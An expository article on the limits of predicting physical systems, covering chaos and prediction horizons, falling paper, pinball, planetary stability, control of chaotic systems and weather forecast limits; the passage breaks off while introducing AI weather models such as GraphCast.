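# Predicting complex systems without trial and error: chaos, computational irreducibility and the limits of simulation

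## Three ways to find out what a system will do

Predicting a physical system means working out its future state from its present one. For much of what engineers build, the physics needed to do this is old. Newton's laws of motion date from the seventeenth century, and the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of air and water, date from the nineteenth. Engineers use the equations to design aircraft, and meteorologists use them to forecast the weather. Yet aircraft makers still fly prototypes, rocket companies lose vehicles on early launches, and car makers crash new models into walls. Why do engineers run these tests if they already know the laws?

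The answer depends on what stands in the way of calculating the result, and several quite different things can.

### State, law and model

The *state* of a system is the set of facts about it at one moment that, together with its law, determine what happens next. For a thrown ball, ignoring air resistance, the state is its position and velocity. The *law* is the rule that determines later states from the current one. In *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices*, Frigg, Bradley and colleagues (2014) write the starting state as x₀ and the law as a family of functions φₜ, one for each length of time t. Predicting the state y after time t is then a single calculation, y = φₜ(x₀).

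The worked example is a pond of fast-breeding fish. Its state is a single number between 0 and 1, r, which is the density of fish as a fraction of the most the pond could hold. Suppose next week's r equals 4r(1 − r). A pond that starts at 0.2 goes to 0.64, then to about 0.92, then to about 0.29.

Real fish may not follow that rule. A *model* is a description of a system, usually a set of equations, that people use in its place, and it can differ from the system's true law. Even very good equations can differ in this way. Navier–Stokes, for example, treats a fluid as continuous and ignores its molecules. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a computer-checked proof, found by the company's AI, that a fluid obeying these equations can start at rest, with only a smooth outside force acting on it, and reach unlimited speed within a finite time, which no real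 fluid can do. The flow in the proof is a very finely balanced vortex, so the result is no reason to distrust the equations for the air over a wing. But it does mean that the equations engineers call the law of fluid motion are a model, which fails outside a certain range.

### Formula, simulation, trial

The first of the three ways is to use a formula that gives the system's state at a chosen time, without working through the moments in between. For example, an astronomer can use formulas for the motions of the Sun and Moon to find out whether there will be an eclipse on a date centuries ahead.

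A *simulation* runs a model of the system step by step on a computer. To forecast tomorrow's weather, for example, a computer starts from today's measurements and calculates how the atmosphere will change, a few minutes at a time, until it reaches tomorrow.

A *physical trial* is any test on the real system or a physical copy of it, such as launching a new rocket.

The fish rule allows both kinds of calculation. We can apply it week by week, which takes fifty steps to reach week fifty. We can also find the angle θ for which the starting density r equals sin²θ. The density after t weeks is then sin²(2ᵗθ), which gives week fifty in one line. Most rules of this sort have no such formula and can only be calculated step by step.

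A sufficiently detailed simulation can resemble a trial. Bradley (2011), in *Scientific Uncertainty*, considers a perfect full-scale replica of the climate. Scientists could run different scenarios on it, as in a laboratory, but it would run too slowly to be useful for forecasting. Models run quickly because they leave things out, but these omissions can also make them misleading. A physical copy includes even the factors its builders didn't think of, but each trial shows only what happens to one object under the conditions that day.

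### Four obstacles

In 1814 the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intelligence for which nothing about the future would be uncertain. Frigg and colleagues break the abilities of this "demon" into three: it knows the exact starting state, it knows the true law, and it can compute φₜ(x) for any state and any time as fast as it likes. People lack all three, and each lack is an obstacle to prediction. A further obstacle comes from logic. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no algorithm can tell, for every computer program and every input, whether the program will ever stop, and some questions about physical systems turn out to be of this kind. The full list is:

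- Nobody knows the starting state exactly.
- The computation takes too long to be of use.
- No general algorithm answers the question in every case.
- The model is wrong, or leaves something out.

The phrase "too complex to predict" can refer to any of these problems, but a system can have one without the others. The fish rule has an exact formula, so it is easy to compute. But the formula doubles θ every week, along with any error in θ. An initial error of one millionth grows to about one after twenty weeks, and by then the forecast is worthless. This growth of tiny differences under a law with no randomness is called chaos. A more accurate count of the fish would improve the forecast for a few weeks, but a faster computer would not help.

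### A falling sheet of paper

All four obstacles can arise when a sheet of paper falls in a room. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell wrote about this kind of fall in 1854, and nobody has found a general solution yet. Howison, Hughes and Iida (2020) therefore ran physical trials in *Large Scale Automated Investigation of Free-Falling Paper Shapes via Iterative Physical Experimentation*. A laser cutter made hundreds of paper circles, squares, hexagons and crosses. A robot arm dropped each from 1.1 metres, either flat or on edge, while two high-speed cameras filmed it. Each fall lasted between one and five seconds, and each whole experiment took about ninety seconds. Some shapes came down steadily or rocked from side to side, some tumbled end over end, and some switched between tumbling and swooping with no apparent pattern. The same shape could fall in more than one of these ways, depending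 on how it started and on the air around it.

Newton's laws describe the motion of the sheet, and the Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of the air. The state of the system includes the velocity of the air at every point nearby, as well as the sheet's position, tilt, speed and spin.

Nobody can measure all of that. Bradley distinguishes two ways a measurement can fall short. If the temperature is 13.452934 degrees, a thermometer may read 13.45, which is correct to two decimal places, or 13.47, which is an error. A robot's grip has both faults. Howison and colleagues noticed that their tumbling circles tended to drift in one direction, and they suspect the cause was a slight, consistent error in the angle of release.

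*Accurate predictions of chaotic motion of a free fall disk* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2021) gives an idea of how much a better measurement would extend a forecast. It uses a simplified model of a disk falling through water, in which the state is only six numbers: two for position, one for tilt, and the three matching velocities. The model doesn't track the water itself, but represents its effect with constants that earlier researchers had fitted to experiments and full fluid simulations. Xu and colleagues ran the model several times from the same starting state, in ordinary computer arithmetic of about sixteen digits, and changed only the length of the time step. After about 250 of the model's units of time, the computed paths had all diverged from one another. With a fine enough time step, each extra decimal digit in the arithmetic kept the path reliable for about eleven units longer. Those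 errors came from rounding, but an error in measuring the disk's release would grow at the same rate, so each tenfold improvement in that measurement would also add about eleven units to the forecast.

Xu and colleagues could use such fine steps because their model had only six numbers to track. Simulating the air as well takes far more computation. Air peels off the edges of a falling sheet in swirls, many of them much smaller than the sheet, and a simulation of the full fluid equations has to follow them all. Loo and Alben (2025) note in *Falling plates with leading-edge vortex shedding* that the computation can be prohibitive for studying long falls of many different plates. The second obstacle, then, is that a computer could in principle step through the equations, but the answer may come too late or require too much computing power. Bradley's example is a forecast of Thursday's weather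 that takes until Friday to compute. Similarly, a slow simulation of a falling sheet of paper is of little use when a robot can finish a real drop every ninety seconds.

The third obstacle concerns questions with no time limit. Suppose someone stirs the air in the room for ever, and a speck of paper drifts with it. Will the speck ever reach the corner by the window? Dyhr, González-Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Turing complete Navier-Stokes steady states via cosymplectic geometry*, constructed steady flows of a viscous fluid that can carry out any computation, in which a drifting particle enters a chosen region if and only if a given program stops. By Turing's theorem, no algorithm can determine in every case whether the particle will arrive. These flows exist in curved mathematical spaces built for the purpose. Xie (2026), in *What the Machine Invented*, describes an AI-written proof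 of a similar result for fluid in ordinary space, stirred by a suitably designed force. Both results concern exact positions, and Xie points out that the stirred version tolerates no imprecision at all, a condition no real speck of paper could meet. The obstacle also doesn't apply to an ordinary dropped sheet that lands within five seconds, because a simulation can run until the sheet is on the floor.

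Researchers studying falling plates have already run into the fourth obstacle. To save computing time, several built models that treat the fluid as having no viscosity and let swirls leave the plate's leading edge only at some moments. Loo and Alben report that plates in these models settle into long glides and dives but never tumble or flutter widely from side to side, although real plates do both. When Loo and Alben let the swirls leave the leading edge continuously, both motions appeared. A more exact starting angle or a faster computer would not have produced them in the older models.

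A model can also describe the sheet correctly but omit something else in the room, such as a draught from an opening door. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* includes such unconsidered outside forces among its sources of uncertainty.

Even a slight fault in a model can make its forecasts badly wrong. Frigg and colleagues suppose that the fish density in their pond really follows a rule slightly different from 4r(1 − r), with the two rules never differing by more than about 0.005 over a single week. They then run 1,024 nearly identical starting densities forward under each rule. After four weeks the two sets of forecasts still overlap fairly well, but after eight they have almost nothing in common. Frigg and colleagues conclude that a wrong model is a worse handicap than an inexact measurement. With the right model, a forecaster can still give sound odds from a rough measurement,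 but a wrong model may lead them to give confident odds on things that will not happen.

Dropping the sheet avoids some of these difficulties, because it takes only a second or two and leaves out no physics. But the next drop will start from a slightly different state, so the sheet may fall another way. Howison and colleagues needed hundreds of drops to map which shapes tend to fall in which style, and even that map does not give the path of the next sheet.

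### A dispute about trial and error

People disagree about how much of this testing a better reasoner could skip. Nikita Sokolsky's *Contra EY* (2022), a reply to the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, argues that new technology always needs slow trial and error in the physical world, so even an AI far more intelligent than any person would take decades to develop it. Others, including some readers who replied to the essay, think better reasoning can replace most of that work, for instance by finding ways to simulate molecules with less computation and by choosing designs whose behaviour is easy to predict.

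## Chaos: how small errors end detailed prediction

In a chaotic system, such as the fish pond, a small error in the starting state grows exponentially. In other systems, an inexact measurement often does little harm. An archer who aims a tenth of a degree too far left misses by about 12 centimetres at 70 metres, and halving the error in the aim halves the miss.

In a chaotic system, small differences grow exponentially while the states stay within limits. Exponential growth alone is not enough. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chaos* (2008) gives the example of a number that grows by a tenth at every step. Two such numbers move apart exponentially, but both keep getting larger, and a forecast that starts 1% wrong stays 1% wrong. A chaotic law stretches small differences and then folds the results back into the same range, as a baker stretches and folds dough. The fish rule, 4r(1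 − r), stretches the densities between 0 and 0.5 over the whole range from 0 to 1 and folds the upper half back over them, so that 0.2 and 0.8 both lead to 0.64. The density never leaves the range and, from almost every start, never settles into a repeating cycle.

Chaos is easy to mistake for randomness. If someone noted each week only whether the pond was more or less than half full, the record from a typical start would look just like a series of coin tosses. But the starting density determines the whole record, so a second pond with exactly the same starting density would produce the same record for ever.

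A system also doesn't have to be complicated to be chaotic. The fish pond is described by a single number, and the model of moving air in which the meteorologist Edward Lorenz found chaos in 1963 has only three equations. By contrast, anyone can predict where the hands of a mechanical watch will be tonight, even though the watch has over a hundred parts.

### The prediction horizon

How far ahead can anyone forecast such a system? Call the error in the starting state δ. After a time t it has grown to about δe^(λt), where λ, the *Lyapunov exponent*, is the average exponential rate at which two nearly identical states move apart. The forecast stops being useful when the error reaches the largest size the forecaster can tolerate, Δ. The time T at which that happens, the prediction horizon, satisfies

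δe^(λT) = Δ.

Dividing by δ and taking logarithms gives

T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ).

For the fish pond, λ is ln 2, or about 0.69 per week, and a starting error of one millionth allows the same twenty weeks of forecasting as before. Each further week requires a count twice as accurate, however accurate it already is, because the error doubles every week. Forecasting to week thirty therefore requires a count about a thousand times as accurate as the original, and week forty about a million times.

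*Complexity Characterization of Dynamical Systems Through Predictability* concludes that the forecast horizon depends mainly on λ and only weakly on the starting error and the tolerance. Halving the error's growth rate would double the horizon. A tenfold better measurement adds only a fixed time, 2.3/λ, which for the fish is a little over three weeks. Accepting a rougher forecast doesn't help much either, for the same reason.

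The formula is a first approximation, and *Predictability*, a review of the subject, gives two reasons why it can mislead. First, λ is an average. Errors grow faster from some states than from others, so a forecaster with equally good measurements may do well one month and badly the next. Second, λ describes the growth of infinitesimal errors, and errors of ordinary size can grow at a different rate. In the atmosphere, for example, errors in small swirls and errors in large storms grow at different rates.

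### Twelve bounces of a pinball

Jeffrey Heninger (2023), of the research group AI Impacts, worked out the horizon for an idealised game of pinball. Three disks stand in a triangle near the top of a flat table. Each has a radius R of 2 centimetres, and the gaps between them, L, are 5 centimetres wide. The ball moves without friction, keeps a constant speed and bounces perfectly. The player wants to keep it bouncing between the disks for as long as possible.

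Now imagine two balls that approach a disk on parallel paths, a tiny distance d apart. Three facts of geometry determine what happens to that distance:

- The disk is curved, so the balls strike it at slightly different angles. A ball whose path passes a distance b from the line through the disk's centre strikes at an angle θ, where b = R sin θ. The two striking angles therefore differ by at least d/R.
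- A ball leaves a surface at the same angle at which it arrived, so a bounce turns it through twice the striking angle. The two paths now point in directions at least 2d/R apart.
- By the time the balls have crossed the gap to the next disk, that angle has opened into a distance of at least L × 2d/R, which is 5d.

Every bounce thus multiplies the error by at least five, and glancing hits multiply it by more. If the starting error is the width of an atom, 10⁻¹⁰ metres, then after twelve bounces it has grown by a factor of at least 5¹², or about 244 million, to at least 2.4 centimetres. This is more than the radius of a disk, so one ball could hit the middle of a disk while the other missed it.

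The horizon formula gives the same answer, with λ equal to ln 5 per bounce, and it also shows that better instruments would help little. Someone who knew the ball's position to a hundredth of a millimetre could forecast nearly five bounces. Measuring it 100,000 times more precisely, to an atom's width, would add about seven bounces, and measuring another 1,000 times more precisely would add only about four. A faster computer would add none, since anyone can trace the path with a ruler and compass.

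### Where quantum uncertainty enters

Under Heisenberg's uncertainty principle, the more definite an object's position is, the less definite its momentum must be. This sets a minimum starting error, but for something as heavy as a steel ball, that minimum is far smaller than the width of an atom. Citing the principle, Heninger treats an atom's width as the smallest error that physics allows and concludes that no intelligence could ever forecast more than twelve bounces.

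Albrecht and Phillips (2012), in *Origin of probabilities and their application to the multiverse*, calculated the quantum limit on aiming a billiard ball. Making the ball's position more definite makes its sideways speed less definite, and uncertainty in sideways speed becomes uncertainty in position by the next collision. The best possible aim balances the two. For a 160-gram ball that rolls one metre at one metre per second, the remaining uncertainty in position is about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷ metres, some two million times smaller than an atom. An error that starts at this size and grows fivefold per bounce would take about 21 bounces to reach the size of a pinball disk.

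Twelve bounces is therefore a practical limit, because at the scale of an atom the surfaces of the ball and the disks are rough and vibrating, and no launcher is nearly that precise. The limit in principle is about nine bounces later. Heninger's broader point survives the correction, because prediction still fails after a small number of bounces even when the minimum error is two million times smaller. On an actual billiard table the balls travel further between collisions, so errors grow faster, and Albrecht and Phillips put the limit at eight collisions. *A Deterministic Model of Free Will* (2025) considers an even smaller error of one Planck length, about 10⁻³⁵ metres, a scale at which physicists have no tested theory. Even then, the direction of a billiard ball would be completely uncertain after about sixteen collisions.

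Detailed prediction fails almost immediately for individual molecules. Albrecht and Phillips estimate that the path of a nitrogen molecule in air is uncertain by about 3 × 10⁻⁹ metres, roughly eighteen times the molecule's radius, before it has collided with anything. Quantum chance therefore already affects which molecule it will hit next.

Quantum mechanics adds a small uncertainty to the starting state that no instrument can remove, and chaos enlarges it until it can be observed. Using a quantum calculation instead of Newton's laws would not solve this problem. Heninger explains that the wave describing where the ball might be widens at the same exponential rate as the error in a Newtonian forecast. After enough bounces, it covers the whole table, and the calculation gives only the odds of finding the ball in each place. On the usual reading of quantum mechanics, even Laplace's demon could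 predict only those odds.

### The planets

The pinball's path can be predicted for only about a second. In the solar system, errors also grow exponentially, but far more slowly. *Is the Solar System stable?* (Laskar, 2012) describes how computer calculations revealed this in the late 1980s, after astronomers had tried for three centuries to show that the planets' motions were regular. An error in the planets' positions grows about tenfold every ten million years. If astronomers misplace the Earth by 15 metres today, their forecast will be wrong by 150 metres in ten million years. In a hundred million years it will be wrong by 150 million kilometres, the distance from the Earth to the Sun.

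Astronomers can still forecast an eclipse centuries ahead, because a few centuries is a tiny fraction of the solar system's prediction horizon. Whether anyone can usefully predict a chaotic system therefore depends on how far ahead they need to see, compared with its horizon.

Beyond the horizon, a calculated path is only one of many possibilities. To find out whether planets might collide, Jacques Laskar and Mickaël Gastineau therefore ran their model of the solar system 2,501 times, and published the results in 2009. The runs started from slightly different positions, all consistent with astronomers' observations, and covered the next five billion years, roughly until the Sun becomes a red giant. Each run took nearly four months, according to *Mercury, Mars, Venus and the Earth* (2009), from IMCCE, the Paris Observatory institute where they worked. The project used seven million hours of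 processor time, most of it on a new French supercomputer.

In about 1% of the runs, Mercury's orbit became unstable and stretched into an ellipse so long that Mercury could hit Venus or the Sun. In the rest, the planets' orbits stayed much as they are now. In one of the unstable runs, the disturbance spread to Mars, Earth and Venus about 3.3 billion years from now. Laskar and Gastineau ran 201 slight variations on that case. Mars hit Earth in 29 of them, Venus hit Earth in 18, and Mars left the solar system in five.

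Nobody can say which of these futures will happen, but estimates of the odds of a collision have been fairly consistent across studies. *Long-term dynamics of the solar system inner planets* (2021) used simplified equations that average over each planet's individual orbits, and found collisions in 42 of 10,560 runs, or 0.4%. By its count, 16 of the 2,501 runs from 2009 ended in an actual collision, or 0.6%. In *On the long-term stability of the Solar System* (2022), which added the slight pull of passing stars, Mercury struck Venus in 20 of 1,920 runs, or about 1%.

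These odds depend much more on the model than on the starting positions. In Einstein's theory of gravity, the long axis of Mercury's orbit turns 0.43 arcseconds a year more than in Newton's, or about one extra degree in 8,000 years. Laskar reports that without this effect the chance of a collision rises from about 1% to 60%. The extra turning keeps Mercury's orbit from turning at the same rate as Jupiter's. When the two rates match, Jupiter's pull stretches Mercury's orbit a little further each time round. Running more simulations with Newton's equations alone would have made the 60% estimate more precise without correcting it.

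### What chaos leaves predictable

We can know the same kind of thing about the fish pond. Nobody can say how full it will be in a year's time, but its average density over many years will be one half. It will be less than a tenth full in about one week out of five, and more than nine-tenths full equally often. These figures follow from the exact formula, sin²(2ᵗθ), because over a long period the doubling angle spends equal time in every part of its range, which determines how often each density occurs. The figures are the same whatever the starting count, except for a few special starts such as a completely empty pond.

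*Science of Chaos or Chaos in Science?* makes a similar point about coin tosses. A single toss is unpredictable in practice, but heads and tails come up about equally often in almost all possible long series of tosses. Laskar found that the shapes and tilts of the inner planets' orbits also follow a simple statistical law over periods longer than 500 million years.

A chaotic system may also stay within a narrow range of states. *Highly stable evolution of Earth's future orbit despite chaotic behavior* (2015) also simulated the next five billion years, and the size, shape and tilt of the Earth's orbit stayed within narrow bands in all 1,600 runs, even when Mercury's orbit became highly unstable. The paper suggests that numerical errors may have caused the Earth's collisions in the 2009 runs, because the earlier program may have used time steps too long to follow Mercury's closest approaches.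 Either way, the Earth's position along its orbit becomes unpredictable long before the orbit itself does.

A simulation can give the right odds even when every path it computes is wrong. Rounding errors grow like any others, so a computed path soon leaves the true path from the same start. But as *How chaotic is chaos?* explains, it stays close to the true path from a slightly different start. That doesn't help predict what one particular ball will do, but it is useful for finding an average over many balls, since one typical path is as good as another.

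A physical trial cannot extend the prediction horizon either, because the next pinball, like the next sheet of paper, will take a different path. With enough launches an experimenter can estimate the odds, but a simulation gives the same odds without a pinball table if the model is right. Chaos alone is therefore a poor reason to build and test something, and doubt about the model is a better one, as the 60% figure for Mercury shows.

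Some chaotic systems have statistics that are no more predictable than their paths. AI Impacts points out that in some of these systems, the probabilities drift unpredictably over time. Others can settle into any of several quite different patterns of behaviour, depending on how they started. A long record from such a system may be a poor guide to what it will do next.

### Steering what nobody can forecast

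Heninger uses the pinball calculation to argue that chaos limits skill as well as foresight, because a player who can't tell what the ball will do can't plan to do consistently well. The main reply is that people can steer something they can't forecast. Heninger's own account of expert play supports this. Professionals catch the ball on a flipper, hold it, and shoot it up a ramp that scores well and returns it to the flippers. They keep it away from places where it would bounce unpredictably. A reader of the AI Impacts essay on superintelligence took the real lesson of the game to be that the expert's skill lies in keeping the ball where the player can still act on it. The twelve-bounce limit applies to forecasting an untouched ball and doesn't obviously limit the score.

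Sometimes chaos even makes steering easier. Ott and Spano (1995), in *Controlling Chaos*, note the paradox that the sensitivity which rules out long forecasts also allows tiny pushes to control the system. The standard method comes from an earlier paper with the same title. Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in *Controlling Chaos*, rely on the fact that a chaotic system typically contains an infinite number of *unstable periodic orbits*. These are patterns that would repeat for ever if nothing disturbed them, but which the system leaves at the slightest disturbance. Their method holds the system on one of these orbits:

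1. Watch the system for a while and record its state once in every cycle. The experimenter doesn't need to know the equations, and it is enough to measure one quantity repeatedly.
2. Find some of the unstable orbits in the record, and choose the one that gives the best performance.
3. Measure how quickly the system leaves that orbit, and in which direction. Also measure how the orbit shifts when someone slightly changes a setting, such as a voltage.
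4. Wait for the system to wander close to the orbit, which it sooner or later will.
5. Change the setting by just enough that, one cycle later, the system will be on a path that leads back to the orbit.
6. Measure again in the next cycle, and correct again.

The fish pond shows how small the corrections can be. Its simplest unstable orbit is a steady density of 0.75, since 4 × 0.75 × 0.25 is 0.75. Without correction, a density of 0.755 becomes 0.740, then 0.770, then 0.709, and soon varies chaotically. The pond's manager might be able to change the 4 in the rule slightly, perhaps by feeding the fish more or less. Raising it to about 4.055 for one week would bring the density from 0.755 back to 0.75.

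The manager's count will be slightly wrong. If it is off by 0.001, the pond will be off by about 0.002 a week later, but the manager then counts again and corrects for that error. Without corrections, an error of 0.001 would ruin the forecast within about ten weeks. Because of them, the manager never needs to forecast more than a week ahead and can hold the pond near 0.75 for as long as the counting continues.

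The smaller the corrections allowed, the longer the wait before they can begin. If the manager can change the 4 by at most 0.1 either way, the density must first come within about 0.009 of 0.75 by itself, which takes about seventy weeks on average. Ott and colleagues tested this trade-off on a computer model with two variables, starting it from 128 random states. The average wait grew as they lowered the limit on corrections, much as their theory predicted. When they added random noise, the system stayed near the chosen orbit most of the time but occasionally burst away from it, and they had to wait for it to return. Weaker noise made these bursts rarer.

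An operator can switch a chaotic system between many different orbits by making small corrections. If a system instead repeats a single stable cycle, small changes in a setting alter that cycle only slightly, and the operator has to rebuild the system to get very different behaviour.

The method also works in physical experiments. *The control of chaos* (Boccaletti, Grebogi and colleagues, 2000) lists successes with this and related techniques on a magnetically driven metal ribbon, electronic circuits, lasers, a chemical reaction and a rabbit's heart. It also describes ways to push a system towards the desired orbit, which can shorten the wait by orders of magnitude. In 2000, controlling systems that behave differently from place to place, such as a turbulent fluid, was still an open problem.

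### A pendulum that stands on its head

Some unstable systems can be stabilized without measuring them. A rigid pendulum balanced upside down on its pivot falls over because any small lean grows exponentially. A single pendulum like this isn't chaotic, but the growing error presents the same difficulty as in a chaotic system. If a motor shakes the pivot up and down fast enough, the pendulum stays upright and returns there after a gentle push. The physicist Pyotr Kapitza explained the effect in 1951.

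Shaking the pivot rapidly up and down can keep an upside-down pendulum upright because the pendulum's lean wobbles in time with the shaking. Near the top of each stroke the pivot accelerates downwards, which tends to pull the pendulum upright. Near the bottom it accelerates upwards, which tends to tip the pendulum over. Both effects are stronger when the pendulum leans more, and it leans slightly more at the top than at the bottom, so the pull towards upright slightly outweighs the push away from it. The difference overcomes gravity if a²ω² is greater than 2gℓ, where a is the height of the shaking above and below its midpoint, ω is 2π times the number of shakes per second, g is the acceleration of gravity, and ℓ is the length of the pendulum. A 10-centimetre pendulum whose pivot moves 1 centimetre each way needs more than about 22 shakes per second. The method works without measuring which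 way the pendulum is leaning.

### The price of control

Controlling a system avoids the need for a hard forecast, but it takes continuing work. Every week, the pond's manager must use a sensor to count the fish and an actuator, the engineering term for a way to change their growth. Shaking a pendulum keeps it upright without a sensor, but it falls soon after the motor stops.

The equipment must also act quickly enough and in the right place. AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) says that the controller must be able to make corrections of the same kind as the disturbances before the disturbances grow much. In the pinball game, that would mean nudging the ball between one bounce and the next. Speed and accuracy can partly substitute for each other. If the pond's manager counts only every fourth week, the counts must be eight times as accurate to keep the density equally close to 0.75. Controlling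 the weather would require adjusting the corrections every day, according to AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023). If the disturbances begin with single molecules deep inside a system, the controller may be unable to reach them.

Boccaletti and colleagues assume that the experimenter doesn't fully know how the system works, and that its equations, even if available, are of limited use because the system is so sensitive. They therefore include a learning period before control begins, in which the experimenter changes a setting on the real system and records how it responds. A good enough model could shorten that period, but the experimenter would still have to measure and correct the system itself for as long as they wanted to control it.

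## Weather: how far ahead forecasts can reach

Nobody can hold the weather near a chosen pattern the way the pond's manager holds the fish population near 0.75, so people have to forecast it. Weather is also the best-measured case of a limit on prediction, because forecasters make new predictions every day and soon find out how large the errors were.

The standard forecast score compares two maps, one forecast and one observed, of the height at which air pressure has fallen to about half its value at sea level. Forecasters subtract the usual height for the time of year from both maps and calculate how closely the remaining highs and lows match. A perfect forecast scores 1, a random guess scores about 0, and by convention a forecast is useful while it scores at least 0.6. *What Is the Predictability Limit of Midlatitude Weather?* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) puts the useful range of the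 best single forecasts, from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), at around ten days, up from seven days thirty years earlier.

In an ordinary chaotic system, each tenfold improvement in measurement extends the forecast by the same amount of time. In 1969 Lorenz argued that the weather is harder to forecast, and that better measurements would not keep adding days at that rate.

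### Small eddies and fast errors

The atmosphere contains motions of every size. A storm system a thousand kilometres across contains clouds, and each cloud contains smaller eddies. Errors in the storm's predicted position double about every three days, errors in the clouds double faster, and errors in the eddies double faster still. Because these motions affect one another, an error in predicting an eddy soon spreads to the forecast of its cloud and eventually to the forecast of the whole storm.

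Palmer (2024), in *The real butterfly effect and maggoty apples*, explains the consequence with an example. Weather models divide the atmosphere into boxes, about 10 kilometres wide in the best global models, and treat the air inside each box as uniform. Suppose that this simplification is the only source of error, and that forecasts are accurate for seven days. Someone then buys a bigger computer and halves the width of the boxes. The model now follows smaller motions, but if errors in those motions double twice as fast, the extra detail adds only 3.5 days. Halving the boxes again adds 1.75 days. The total is

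7 + 3.5 + 1.75 + … = 14 days,

and no number of halvings will take it past 14.

The formula for ordinary chaos, T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ), has no such ceiling. The Lyapunov exponent λ stays the same however small the starting error δ becomes, so a forecaster can reach any horizon by making δ small enough. *Power law error growth in multi-hierarchical chaotic systems* (2019) considers what happens if errors grow faster the smaller they are. Suppose an error of size δ grows at the rate aδ^(−β), where a and β are positive constants. The time it takes to reach the tolerance Δ is then

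T = (Δ^β − δ^β)/(aβ).

As δ shrinks towards zero, T approaches Δ^β/(aβ), a finite number of days. If β is 1, each halving of the starting error adds half as much time as the previous halving, as in Palmer's example. Some evidence suggests that real forecasting models behave like this. The same paper cites a study of the main US global model in which the growth rate became very large as the errors became small.

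Palmer calls this stronger kind of unpredictability the real butterfly effect. Lorenz had it in mind in 1972 when he asked whether the flap of a butterfly's wings in Brazil could set off a tornado in Texas. His three-equation model of 1963 is chaotic but lacks this property because it doesn't describe how large and small motions interact.

Lorenz's argument depends on how much energy the small motions carry. Zhang and colleagues give the condition in terms of the atmosphere's energy spectrum, the amount of kinetic energy at each wavelength. If halving the wavelength cuts the energy by a factor of less than eight, small errors double faster than large ones and the forecast horizon is finite. If the energy drops more steeply, there may be no limit. For motions between tens and hundreds of kilometres across, the factor seems to be closer to three.

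No one has proved that the Navier–Stokes equations have a finite prediction horizon. Palmer links the question to the problem about those equations that OpenAI's AI has since solved, but that proof doesn't establish how errors grow in ordinary turbulence. Real air also differs from the equations at the smallest scales. *Butterfly Effects in Turbulence* (2026) points out that random molecular motion becomes significant for very small errors, and that any account of the horizon has to include it.

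### Where the two weeks came from

The theory that forecasts must eventually fail doesn't give a time limit, as Lorenz (1975) noted. To find the limit, researchers run a model twice from slightly different starting states and measure how long the two runs stay similar.

In 1966, a panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney estimated how far ahead forecasts could reach, using the best atmospheric models then available. One of the modellers recalls in *Early history of global atmospheric and climate modeling at NCAR* that he showed Charney a plot in which the difference between two runs levelled off after about three weeks. The panel estimated that small errors double every five days and put the limit for detailed forecasts at "about two weeks in the winter and somewhat longer in the summer".

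The evidence for the two-week limit was rough. *Exploring the Origin of the Two-Week Predictability Limit* quotes the panel's finding that forecasts in some runs took 19, 26 or 29 days to lose all value, depending on the kind of error introduced. The paper compares the limit to Moore's law in computing, describing it as a reasonable extrapolation from early results rather than a law of fundamental physics.

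More detailed models gave shorter doubling times for small errors. One from 1969 gave three days. Lorenz (1982), in *Atmospheric predictability experiments with a large numerical model*, found about 2.4 days for the ECMWF model, using forecasts that ECMWF had already made. Each day, the centre had one forecast for the next day made that day and another made the day before. The two differed slightly, and Lorenz followed such pairs over 100 days to measure how fast the model enlarged a small difference.

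Lorenz explained why halving the measurement errors would not add three days to every forecast, even though errors in the models took three days to double. The models left out thunderstorms and smaller disturbances, in which errors double within hours or minutes. Even if forecasters could measure all the large weather systems perfectly, these small disturbances would within a day or so create errors in them as large as those already caused by poor measurements. He still thought that ten-day forecasts could become as good as seven-day forecasts then were, and the useful range has since grown by about three days.

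### What better measurements would add

Zhang and colleagues tried to measure how much forecasts could still improve. They ran ECMWF's 9-kilometre model for 20 days from each of six dates, three in December 2015 and three in June 2016. For each date they made ten runs whose starting states differed by about as much as today's measurement errors, and ten more with differences a tenth as large.

The runs were useful for about ten days with realistic errors and for 13 to 15 days with the smaller errors, so making the starting data ten times as accurate would add three to five days. The gains shrink as the data improve. Zhang and colleagues estimate that halving today's error would add about two days. If every further halving added as much, a tenfold improvement would add six to seven days rather than three to five.

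By day 15, even the tiny differences had changed the simulated weather completely. One altered run forecast extreme cold across most of the United States for 8 January 2016 and slightly mild weather in northern Europe. In fact, northern Europe was unusually cold, and most of the United States was close to normal. The unaltered run also missed the European cold, and its weather maps differed from the altered run's by about as much as they differed from the observed weather.

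Smaller weather features become unpredictable sooner. In the runs with tiny errors, the forecast lost all value within three days for features less than 200 kilometres across, and within ten days for those less than 1,000 kilometres across. The errors first appeared where it was raining, then grew with the surrounding storms, and after three days had spread all the way around the middle latitudes.

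To estimate what even better data would achieve, Zhang and colleagues fitted an equation to the growth of the error:

dε/dt = (aε + b)(1 − ε).

Here ε is the error as a fraction of its largest possible value, a is the rate at which errors grow in large weather systems, and b is the rate at which thunderstorms and other small disturbances add error. The b term makes the error grow even from a perfect start. Without it, the equation describes ordinary chaos, with an error that grows until it levels off at its maximum. According to the equation, improving the data beyond the tenfold step would extend the forecast by only hours or minutes. This is an extrapolation, since none of the runs started with errors so small.

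The experiment also compares a model with itself, so its result is right only if errors grow in the model as they do in the atmosphere. A single pair of runs using a different model with 3-kilometre boxes showed similar growth. Zhang and colleagues suspect that errors will grow faster in future models with more small-scale detail, which would make two weeks an optimistic figure.

Small eddies may matter less for today's forecasts. Durran and Gingrich (2014) examined simulations of two winter storms in which the starting errors were largest at the longest wavelengths. They suggest that forecasts of medium-sized weather systems often fail because of errors in the large-scale pattern, which better observations could reduce.

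### Month-long forecasts made in hindsight

A recent result from an AI weather model seems to break the two-week limit. Such models learn from past weather instead of solving the equations of fluid motion. Google DeepMind's GraphCast, for example, is a neural network trained on 37 years of ERA5, a record of past weather that ECMWF produced by combining observations with a physics-based model. GraphCast predicts the state of the atmosphere six hours ahead from its current state and its state six hours ago. Users feed each prediction back in to extend the forecast.

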